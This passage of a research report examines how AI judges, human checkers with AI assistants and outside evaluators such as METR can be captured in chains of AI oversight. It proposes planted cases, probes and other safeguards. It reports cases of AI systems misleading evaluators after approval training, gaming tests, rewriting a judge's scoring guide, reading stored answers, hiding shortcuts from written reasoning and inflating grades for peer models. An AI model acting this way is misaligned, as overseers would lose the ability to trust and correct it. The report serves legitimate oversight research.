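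These comparisons also make the judges look more reliable than they would be in a chain of overseers, because the models being judged were seldom stronger than the judges. The rationalisations that frontier models recognised came from a model with eight billion parameters that had not been trained against a judge. In a chain, the strong system is usually more capable than its checker. The consultancy experiments suggest that this makes judging worse, since stronger consultants won more agreement from their judges and left them less accurate. A frontier model that recognises a small model's rationalisations could still be misled by the next generation, as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was by a persuasive argument for the katana, and there may be no larger model to notice the error.

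## What happens to people who oversee a strong system through an AI assistant?

An official who distrusts AI judges could hire a person to check the chemical plant analysis. That person cannot verify 500 technical pages alone either, so they work with an AI assistant, which may be the strong system itself. This person is then the intermediary. In early experiments, assistance helped people find errors. But later work found that people tend to settle on the assistant's answer, that training an AI on their approval makes its wrong answers harder for them to reject, and that writing with a slanted assistant shifts their opinions.

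### Early gains

The sandwiching experiment by Bowman and colleagues used a long-outdated chatbot from 2022. Participants answered specialised exam questions and questions about stories of around 5,000 words that they had only five minutes to read.

| Who answered | Exam questions right | Story questions right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, with the best method | 66% | 67% |
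| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Combined vote of people with the model | 78% | 86% |
| Experts, or readers without a time limit (earlier estimates) | 90% | 94% |

The participants developed their own ways of testing the model. They asked about each possible answer separately and cleared the conversation in between, so that an earlier mistake would not affect the next reply. For the stories, they asked for a quotation and looked it up. They learned to trust the model on facts but not on arithmetic or long chains of reasoning.

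These averages come from only four people per task. Bowman and colleagues excluded a fifth person from each group who had beaten the model without help, because sandwiching requires participants who need help. They also revealed the right answer after every question, feedback that real overseers would not get. The participants were sometimes overconfident. When their combined vote on an exam question had the highest confidence the scale allowed, it was right 81% of the time.

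Researchers at OpenAI tried a more directed kind of help, in which a model lists possible faults and a person decides which are real. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked people to criticise summaries of stories and articles. Those who saw up to eight model-written criticisms reported about 50% more faults. Some of these might have been false alarms, so the researchers also had writers hide a flaw in some summaries. People with assistance found the hidden flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for people without assistance. The writers judged about the same share of each group's criticisms valid.

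In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to criticise code. When the code contained naturally occurring model errors, reviewers preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time. Experienced contractors wrote more complete reviews with CriticGPT than without it, and reported fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT did alone.

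CriticGPT also checked ChatGPT answers that a human reviewer had rated flawless. When it flagged a problem, a person who read its critique agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Second reviewers without a critique marked down only 6% of the "flawless" answers. The comparison somewhat favours the critic, because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged, and a critique can sway its reader.

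A list of faults also makes people less likely to notice the faults it omits. Most of the faults that assisted people reported to Saunders and colleagues came from the model's list, and people edited only 15% of the criticisms they used. The same experiments suggested that even large models can detect some flaws that they don't state. If an assistant's list leaves out the unsupported assumptions about safety valves, the person's report to the official will probably leave them out too. McAleese and colleagues warn that critic models may remove some human biases while introducing new, consistent ones.

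### Deferring to a model that is usually right

The reanalysis by Recchia and colleagues suggested that some of the gain on exam questions came from people deferring to the model when they didn't know the answer. That strategy will help less as models come to know everything their users know. Deference doesn't explain the gain on the story questions, where the number of messages made no difference to accuracy. Participants there had the story in front of them and could check the model's quotations against it, which may be why assistance worked so well.

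Recchia and colleagues chose questions about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language, so that prior knowledge would not help. They gave 192 people four two-choice questions each. Participants gave a first answer, chatted with GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, and answered again. They knew that the model was usually but not always right. When asked directly, the model answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly.

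Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%. If they had simply copied the model's direct answer, it would have risen to 75%.

When the model's direct answer was wrong, people ended up right in 72 of 192 cases, or 38%. Their overall score implies that they were right about 82% of the time when the model was right. The 38% overstates how well they questioned the model, because in 20 of the 72 cases it argued for the right answer during the chat. Questioning corrected the wrong answer in 40 of the 192 cases, or about one in five, when people caught the model contradicting itself or pieced the answer together from what it told them.

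The chat raised people's confidence in the model's answer less when the answer was wrong. It typically multiplied the odds they gave to that answer by 2.2, compared with 4.5 when the answer was right. Someone who started at even odds would end up 69% sure of a wrong answer and 82% sure of a right one.

Half the participants also read model-written arguments for both answers before the chat. Their overall accuracy was not significantly higher (73% against 69%), but they did better on the questions the model got wrong. The researchers had not planned the analysis that produced this second result.

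### Research that supports a wrong answer

In a second study, Recchia and colleagues gave people more time and access to the web, because seven minutes with a chatbot and no other sources is a weak form of oversight. They paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 similar questions over several weeks. For each question, participants stated how likely each answer was, read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. GPT-4 was again right 75% of the time. Half the participants also received suggestions from GPT-4 about what to look up.

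Participants scored 74% without the suggestions and 73% with them. The suggestions did not significantly help even when GPT-4's answer was wrong, perhaps because experts considered only about 40% of them useful. Ten other people did the same research without any AI and also scored 73%. Two of these ten beat all 106 assisted participants, and two did worse than nearly all of them. Ten people are too few to show that assistance is useless, but the assisted participants did no better than they would have by accepting every GPT-4 answer without reading it.

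Their research nevertheless made them more confident in GPT-4's answers, whether right or wrong. The researchers offered a later group a bonus of $15 for each correct answer, but this did not prevent the increase in confidence.

Recchia and colleagues attribute the result to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to favour information that supports what a person already believes. A wrong answer usually contains many true statements, and each one a person verifies can seem to support the conclusion. Someone checking the plant analysis might look up a valve's pressure rating and last test date, find both correct, and become more confident in an assumed failure rate that neither fact supports.

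Recchia and colleagues point out that evaluators often know or can guess what a model would claim, such as that it is safe, without reading its answer. That expectation can bias them before any oversight method begins, and an employer who hopes for good news may strengthen this effect.

The gains of 2022 also look unusual compared with older research on people working with AI. Recchia and colleagues cite Vaccaro and colleagues' review of 106 experiments, which found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. When the AI was better than the person, as a strong system would be, the team usually did worse than the AI alone.

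### Answers that fit how people check

Training can also adapt a model to the habits of the people who judge it. Developers commonly train a model to score well with a reward model that predicts human ratings. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how this training affected people's ability to spot errors.

They compared small models before and after such training. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide which of two answers about a long text was right, after seeing a model's choice and its argument. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it on their own tests. Neither group knew which version of the model they were judging.

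| Task and training signal | Evaluators' error rate before | Error rate after | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading, predicted ratings of similar arguments | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, predicted preferences of chatbot users | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

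Training raised approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely improved the answers. After one kind of training, the readers did worse than chance. The programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests, so lack of effort does not explain the errors.

On the reading task, the trained models argued more consistently for wrong answers and supported them with selected or invented evidence. On the programming task, Wen and colleagues imitated human approval by rewarding programs that passed the two easiest tests, because they had noticed that people usually try a few simple ones. The trained model's faulty programs were harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, which were the kind the model had learned to pass. In one example, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 27% of the full set. Before training, the model's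 program passed 58% of the full set, but its mistake was easy to find.

Nobody had instructed the models to mislead. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers instead of approval, the models became more accurate and their mistakes fooled people far less often, so the approval signal was the cause. The figures depend on short time limits and on models with only seven billion parameters. Still, the outputs came to depend on what the evaluators failed to check, so training turned a blind spot into capture. A developer who spot-checks a few answers could be fooled in the same way.

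AI assistants face the same pressure if their training rewards them for pleasing the people they help. CriticGPT was trained on contractors' ratings of its critiques. McAleese and colleagues first had contractors insert a subtle bug into the code, so the person rating a critique knew of at least one real fault it should mention. Contractors agreed less when rating critiques of unaltered code, and critics trained only on those ratings performed much worse.

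### Writing with an opinionated assistant

The person checking the plant must also write a report, and an assistant may suggest sentences for it. Experiments on such suggestions are the most direct tests of capture by framing in people, because they measure the writers' own views after they stop using the assistant.

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The rest used a tool based on GPT-3 that suggested how to continue their sentences, and they could accept its suggestions word by word or ignore them. The researchers had secretly instructed the tool to favour one side.

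People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as unassisted writers to argue in its favour, and a critical assistant had the opposite effect. The writers' own opinions changed less. In a survey after the task, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. On average, assisted writers' opinions differed from those of unassisted writers by 0.22 standard deviations in one direction and 0.19 in the other, which researchers usually consider small.

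Laziness explains only part of the effect on the posts. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestion. Those who finished quickly followed the assistant's position most, but those who spent four to six minutes writing five sentences still leaned toward it.

Only 10% of people who already agreed with the assistant, and 30% of those who disagreed with it, noticed that its suggestions were unbalanced. About one in five of those who disagreed thought it had influenced their argument.

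The writers' posts leaned towards the assistant's side from the first sentence, whereas persuasion by new arguments should have produced a gradual drift. Jakesch and colleagues could not establish how the influence worked, but they suggest that the act of writing contributed, since people partly infer their opinions from what they find themselves saying.

*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in March 2026) reports a larger follow-up on more divisive subjects, with two experiments and 2,582 participants. The subjects included the death penalty, standardised testing and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Opinions again moved towards the assistant's position, and most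 participants were unaware of its bias.

Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports that biased suggestions shifted opinions by roughly half a point on a scale from 1 to 5, even among people who did not accept the suggested text. That is enough to move someone from neutral to halfway towards mild agreement. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that the suggestions also shifted opinions more than reading ready-made arguments did.

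The researchers told some participants about the assistant's bias before they wrote and others afterwards, but neither warning helped prevent the shift. An employer who only reminds staff that their assistant may be biased should therefore not expect much protection.

How long the shift lasts is unknown. The reported effects come from surveys taken after a single writing task, so the new opinions might have faded by the next day. Daily use could reinforce them or teach people to recognise the slant. It is also uncertain whether professional standards would shift as opinions on social issues do. An engineer with a written code might hold to it more firmly, but someone with no settled view about valves might adopt the assistant's more easily.

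AI help with writing a report may also mislead the official who reads it. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) investigates how such help changes readers' impressions of a writer and the writer's views. An official might then misjudge what the checker thinks, even if the checker's opinion has not changed.

### Reliance or a new standard?

*Automation bias* is the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct and to pay too little attention to evidence against it. It affects how a person judges a particular answer, whereas capture by framing changes the standard they apply to every answer.

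Suppose an engineer spends a year reviewing plant analyses with an assistant that never questions the valve assumptions, and she stops questioning them too. Her employer then has her review an analysis alone. If she objects to the assumptions as she used to, she had been relying too heavily on the assistant, and a better assistant would solve the problem. If she accepts them, her own standard has changed, and replacing the assistant will not restore it. The reports written during that year would look the same to the official in either case.

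Most of the evidence concerns people's judgments of particular answers. Recchia and colleagues found that the freelancers became too confident in individual claims from GPT-4, but did not test whether the freelancers became more lenient in general. Only the writing experiments measured people's views apart from the assistant's answers, and they surveyed only opinions about society, after a single task.

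None of these experiments followed expert overseers for months to see whether their standards changed. The freelancers worked for weeks, but few had relevant professional experience, and the main comparisons were between confidence before and after each question, not between early and late questions. McAleese and colleagues collected ratings from experienced programmers over several months, but only to measure the quality of the critiques.

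This gap matters because regulators already rely on such people. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn that poorly designed oversight can create an illusion of control by making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so. In one of their examples, a radiologist reviews brain scans that an AI tool has marked for possible bleeding, and a senior radiologist audits the diagnoses. The audit could catch overreliance on the tool, but it might miss a change of standard if the senior radiologist had used the same tool for just as long.

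## How can capture be detected and prevented?

Developers of the most advanced AI systems already use models to grade, monitor and measure other models. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. The estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Nothing suggests that these ratings were biased, and a biased model might give its own family either too much credit or too little. But the public gets the estimate through these intermediary models and cannot tell how carefully they read the material they rated.

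Outside evaluators use models in the same way. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier AI models, had an AI system review the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the review helped establish that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, and caught many cases of cheating. METR became more confident in these results after OpenAI answered a checklist of questions. METR's public findings about GPT-5 therefore depended partly on another model and partly on the developer's answers.

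### An outside checker with inside data

METR's 2026 work on Anthropic is a well-documented case of an outside checker that needs the developer's cooperation. The work concerned how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's own research. Anthropic's safety policy sets an early-warning threshold for this acceleration.

By February, Anthropic's models did so well on its tests of research ability that the tests were no longer informative. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff instead. METR (2026) found that the conclusion of Anthropic's February risk report was not adequately supported. METR considered the survey weak evidence because the sample was small, the framing was problematic and people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

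Anthropic wrote in its public August report that AI had sped up the company's research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version, read by METR, in which Anthropic was less certain. Anthropic's central estimate there was a speedup factor of just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a factor above two plausible. From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR judged that the public report had understated the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

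That review was part of a larger assessment, for which METR spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. The main conclusion was that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate is very uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3, and that different analyses of the benchmark scores gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9.

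In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR controlled the methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could decline requests for data and redact anything that was not public. METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers move faster. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

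Two earlier METR reviews lost much less to redaction. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, left out almost nothing that mattered to its conclusions. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) drew only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic made no redactions, although it could have vetoed the review. An evaluator with deeper access probably sees more material that competitors would want, so it may be able to share less of what it sees with its readers.

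METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free access to AI models, which it used mostly to analyse data. METR's public disagreement with the company is evidence against capture by incentive, but weaker evidence against capture by information, because METR could dispute only what it had seen.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. It also set a standard of independence: evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it. This standard removes the most obvious incentives to favor the company, but an evaluator that wants access again still needs its goodwill. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena would create a legal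 right to the evidence that does not depend on the company's goodwill.

A checker with access also needs a way to judge what it finds. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the term "auditing" is premature while researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Financial auditors can apply rules that others wrote, but AI evaluators often have to develop their own standards. They may also learn much of what they know about the subject from the company they are evaluating, which makes capture by framing possible.

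### Planting faults

A captured checker and a sensibly deferential one both agree with the strong system most of the time. To tell them apart, an official needs either cases with known answers or a controlled change that should make no difference to the checker's verdict.

A *planted case* is a test with a known answer. The official's staff may be unable to find a subtle fault in 500 pages about a chemical plant, but they can create one, for example by deleting a failed valve test from the records, and then they know it is there. McAleese and colleagues used the same method when they had contractors insert bugs into code.

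The most useful test puts the same fault into two analyses, one by the strong system and one by human engineers. A captured checker catches the engineers' fault but lets the strong system's pass, while a checker with an ordinary blind spot misses both. Repeating the test every few months with fresh wording would show whether the difference is growing. Staff must also keep the planted analyses away from anyone who might act on them.

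According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), METR tested AI monitors by giving agents a hidden task alongside their assigned one and having another model watch for it. The researchers measured how detection depended on the relative strength of agent and monitor, and on whether the monitor could read the agent's reasoning. People can also take the role of the strong system. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a researcher who spent weeks inside Anthropic looking for weaknesses in its monitoring of AI agents.

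Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, recommends planting some cases that no honest system can pass, such as a question whose answer appears nowhere in the material supplied. A perfect score then shows that the system found the answer key or that the judge approves any answer. In one of Wahi's systems, agents had reached a 100% pass rate by reading stored answers, when their true rate was 68%.

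### How many planted cases are enough?

A handful of planted cases can reveal a collapse in a checker's standards but not a moderate shift. In the experiment by Gupta and colleagues, one judge called 33.1% of borderline answers unsafe without any notice about the stakes and 23.3% with a notice about deployment. If these were detection rates on planted faults, the number of cases needed in each condition would be roughly

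*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the true rates are equal, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. With these rates, the calculation is 7.84 × 0.400 / 0.0096, or about 330 cases per condition and 660 in all.

Smaller shifts are much harder to detect. The judges in that experiment typically shifted by only two or three points, and telling 33% from 30% takes nearly 3,800 cases per condition.

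Giving the checker the same cases in both conditions reduces the number of cases needed. If a notice makes 12 verdicts in 100 more lenient and 2 in 100 stricter, about 110 cases, each judged twice, are enough to detect the shift. This works well for an AI checker with no memory, but a person would probably remember the case.

Choosing the right faults to plant can reduce the number of cases needed even further. Suppose a checker used to catch 80% of faults of every kind and now catches only 20% of those about safety valves. If a tenth of the planted cases are about valves, its overall rate falls from 80% to 74%, and detecting that drop takes almost 800 cases before the change and as many after it. If all the planted cases are about valves, about a dozen in each period would be enough. But the official's staff would already have to suspect that the checker was missing valve faults.

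Planted cases are a poor test for capture by framing. If everyone involved accepts that a plant is safe when it passes every simulated emergency, nobody will write a test case about an emergency that the simulations leave out. Someone from outside the chain, such as an accident investigator, would be more likely to think of one.

Planted cases need to be kept secret, because a strong system or checker that can recognise them may behave differently on them. The Gujarat auditors, similarly, did not know in advance which readings the engineering colleges would repeat.

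### Changing what the checker reads

Researchers can also test for capture by having the overseer judge the same case with and without the strong system's explanation. In Howe and Carroll's experiment, the judge accepted answers that came with a persuasive explanation but correctly marked the same answers wrong without one. A changed verdict doesn't prove capture by itself, because a good explanation should change some verdicts.

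Planted cases can separate help from persuasion. Imagine 100 sound analyses and 100 faulty ones, which the checker judges with and without the explanations.

| What the checker reads | Sound analyses accepted | Faulty analyses accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No explanations | 60 | 30 |
| Explanations that help | 85 | 15 |
| Explanations that only persuade | 85 | 55 |

In the last row, the checker accepts 25 more analyses of each kind, so the explanations have made it more lenient without helping it tell good work from bad.

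It also helps to compare how judges from different model families rule on the same cases. If only one judge keeps approving the valve assumptions, someone should check those assumptions. Agreement is less informative, because even models from different companies make many of the same mistakes.

### Looking inside the checker

Even when nobody knows the right answer, researchers can look for signs that a suggestion determined a model's verdict. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) gave three small open models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that an expert favoured answer B. They labelled a model's reasoning *motivated* if the model switched to the hinted answer, and *aligned* if it would have chosen that answer anyway.

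They discarded cases where the written reasoning mentioned the hint and used the rest to train a *probe*, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input. The labels came from comparing the model with itself, so this method does not require an answer key.

A probe that read each model's activity at the end of its reasoning separated motivated from aligned cases better than GPT-5-nano did after reading the whole text, though only slightly better for one of the three models. A probe applied before the model had written anything did about as well as GPT-5-nano. The early probes were also tested on picking out motivated cases from all others, including those where the model would go on to resist the hint. They ranked a random motivated case above a random case of another kind 65% to 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

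A probe could also detect the hint when the text did not mention it. In one model, the probe identified the hinted option 99% of the time at the start of the reasoning, hardly more often than chance in the middle, and 95% of the time near the end. The model seems to have used the hint again when producing its answer.

For the plant checker, the hint would be the strong system's conclusion that the plant is safe. A probe could flag verdicts that probably depend on that conclusion, and people could examine those cases first. But the probe would detect only the conclusion's influence and not whether the verdict was wrong, so a verdict that changed for a good reason would look much like one that changed for a bad reason.

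The evidence also comes from models with at most eight billion parameters and from multiple-choice questions with obvious hints attached. A more capable reader than GPT-5-nano might have done better from the text alone. Outside evaluators could use a probe only if the developer gave them access to the checker's internal activity.

### Ten ways to prevent capture

Most preventive designs protect against one kind of capture and leave others untouched.

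| Design | Mainly protects against | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A fresh conversation for each verdict | Leniency towards the checker's own work | Processing the material again |
| Hiding the author and the stakes | Favouritism | The checker can't use what is known about the author's weaknesses |
| Access to raw evidence | Capture by information | More reading, and risks to confidential data |
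| Varied models | Errors that copies share | Some of the models will be weaker |
| Rotation | Growing familiarity | Lost experience |
| Random assignment | Choosing a lenient checker | Keeping several qualified checkers ready |
| Rewards from outside the relationship | Capture by incentive | Independent money, or independent training data |
| Checks that cannot be argued with | Persuasion | They cover only what a rule can express |
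| Sampled human audits | Slow drift | Expert time |
| Written instructions | Open favouritism | Almost none |

Using a *fresh conversation* has the most direct evidence, since models in tests by Khullar and colleagues judged their own work less leniently there. The developer's software pastes in the work as material for review, so it does not appear as the checker's own earlier output. The software can also present the strong system's objections as documents to compare, since Kim and Khashabi's models yielded more readily to objections presented as messages from a user.

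Hiding the author's name will probably achieve less, because an explicit label had little effect in the same tests. Hiding the stakes looks more promising, because a grader that doesn't know the passing grade can't raise a score just enough to reach it. The graders in the peer-protection tests knew both the passing grade and the consequences. Removing this information from the instructions is easy, but a grader that can search company files may still find it.

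*Raw evidence* lets a checker look beyond what the strong system selected. The judges tested by Kumar and colleagues went from slightly better than guessing to clearly useful when they could see the source. The strong system must also be unable to alter the records, or a checker may be comparing one forgery with another. The checker should be able to read the strong system's records, but the strong system should not be able to read the checker's, since the agents with perfect scores in Wahi's system had been able to read material meant for the judge.

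### Choosing and paying the checker

*Varied models* can correct one another where copies of a single model would agree, as they did in the mixed panels of Carro and colleagues. Varied models may still share errors, so a developer should measure how often they fail on the same planted cases before counting them as independent.

*Rotation* is common among human overseers, and the studies of factory and restaurant inspections give some support for it. An AI checker's replacement needs to be a model with different training, not just a fresh copy of the same one. Rotation may also hide a gradual shift, because each new checker brings its own standards. Running one old, unchanged checker on a sample of current work would help reveal it. No experiment has yet tested rotation in a chain of AI overseers.

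*Random assignment* of checkers stops a developer from sending each analysis to the one most likely to approve it. It also prevents a strong system from adapting its work to a single checker, though a system trained against a changing group of checkers could still learn the weaknesses they share. The Gujarat trial succeeded, but it combined random assignment with other measures, so the separate effect of random assignment is unknown.

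*Outside rewards* protect a checker's incentives. A human auditor can be paid from a fund that the audited firm does not control. An AI checker can be trained on cases with known answers instead of on whether the official approves the plant. The reward has to penalize false alarms as well as missed faults, or training will produce a checker that objects to everything. An official who receives 100 warnings a week, 90 of them baseless, will soon ignore the ten valid ones too.

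### Checks that cannot be argued with

Some tasks do not need a judge. For example, a short program can confirm that every valve in the plant's parts list has a test record and that each failure rate in the analysis matches its source, and no explanation will change the program's result.

Wahi adopted such checks after months of running systems in which one model rewrote another's instructions to raise its score. In an early version, a judge rated codebases from 1 to 5, and its ratings differed from the reference scores by 0.96 points on average. The optimising model replaced the judge's scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge then produced text without any ratings, and the surrounding software silently filled in a 3 each time. Because the 3s were closer on average to the reference scores than the judge's own ratings had been, the average error fell to 0.92, and the system adopted the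 placeholder as an improvement.

In the later design, a change must pass mechanical checks and get approval from a judge, which cannot override the checks. The system then keeps the change only if measured performance does not fall. Different models diagnose the problem, propose the change and judge it. None of them can apply the change or remember earlier rounds. These restrictions limit what one captured model can do, because the judge's approval is no longer enough for a change to be kept.

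Wahi reports what worked in one set of products and does not provide a controlled comparison. The test suites were small, with 9 to 100 cases, and most were run once. The design also lets the proposing model retain the judge's objections while it revises a rejected change, so the model may learn to satisfy the judge instead of solving the problem.

Models can learn to game mechanical checks too, as the programming models in Wen and colleagues' study did with two simple tests. Keeping some checks secret would make this harder. But no program can decide whether the 300 simulated emergencies were the right ones, so some of the checking will always need judgment.

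*Sampled human audits* return that part to people. Rarer failures require larger samples. If a captured checker wrongly approves one analysis in 50, auditors who re-examine 20 random analyses have a 67% chance of finding no failures. With 100 analyses, the chance is 13%. Re-examining 100 analyses of 500 pages each would take a large staff, so auditors might instead pick individual claims and trace each to the original test record. This would catch unsupported numbers but could miss conflicts between distant pages.

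These percentages assume that an auditor recognises every failure in the sample. Auditors who use the same assistant as the checker may share its assumptions, so people who work without it should do at least some of the audits.

### Telling a checker to be strict

A developer can also instruct a checker not to be more lenient towards copies of itself or its successors than towards other models. This takes almost no effort and may help if the checker would otherwise assume it was expected to be loyal to them.

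The evidence suggests that instructions alone are weak protection. Khullar and colleagues tried phrases such as "objectively judge this" and "judge this fairly" in fresh conversations and saw only minor changes, though they did not test whether such phrases could remove the bias in a model's own conversation. Howe and Carroll's models had clear written rules but reasoned their way around them when training had rewarded the opposite behavior. Warning people about a slanted writing assistant did not protect them from its influence either.

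Written instructions still give auditors a rule to enforce. If a checker inflates a grade after being explicitly told not to, its developer cannot attribute the result to a reasonable difference of opinion. In the peer-protection tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 often openly refused to give a grade that would shut down another model. Every reluctant checker could be instructed to do the same, because an official can replace a checker that refuses but may never notice one that quietly raises the score.

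### Designs that conflict

Withholding the strong system's explanation protects a checker from persuasion but also removes help the checker may need. The checker might spend its effort reconstructing a calculation that two sentences would have made clear, or reject a correct result because it cannot follow the reasoning.

A compromise is to collect two verdicts. The checker first judges the analysis without the explanation and records its reasons, then reads the explanation and judges again. The official sees both verdicts and can ask for an audit when they differ. This takes roughly twice as much work. The checker might also defend its first verdict simply because it gave it, so a second copy could give the later verdict in a fresh conversation. If the subject is so difficult that the first verdict is usually wrong, almost every case will need an audit and the arrangement will save little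 work.

A checker that starts a fresh conversation for each analysis cannot notice patterns across them, such as the same unsupported valve assumption appearing in 30 analyses. Wahi's system keeps its history in a scorecard outside the judging models. An official could similarly compare the pages after the checker has finished each one, but whoever does the comparison becomes another intermediary.

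Raw evidence can reveal which system produced the work, even when the developer tries to hide it from the checker. Test logs often contain the name of the system that ran them, and deleting identifying details may also remove a clue to what went wrong. The developer may therefore have to choose between full and anonymised logs according to the main risk. If that risk is that the checker sees only selected information, it should have the full logs. If the risk is that the checker favours a particular model, a neutral person could remove the names and keep the originals for audits.

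Training a checker to resist capture can also make capture harder to detect. Planted cases are valuable for training, but a checker trained on them may learn to spot planted faults while still missing natural ones. Similarly, if a developer trains the checker until a probe stops flagging it, the checker may have become independent or may only have changed the internal activity that the probe measures. In the Gemini training run that Dragan and Popa described, a misapplied penalty taught the model to leave shortcuts out of its written reasoning. Developers therefore need to reserve some planted cases, and at least one probe, that never influence training. They must also replace planted cases as they leak, which takes time from the same experts who conduct the audits.
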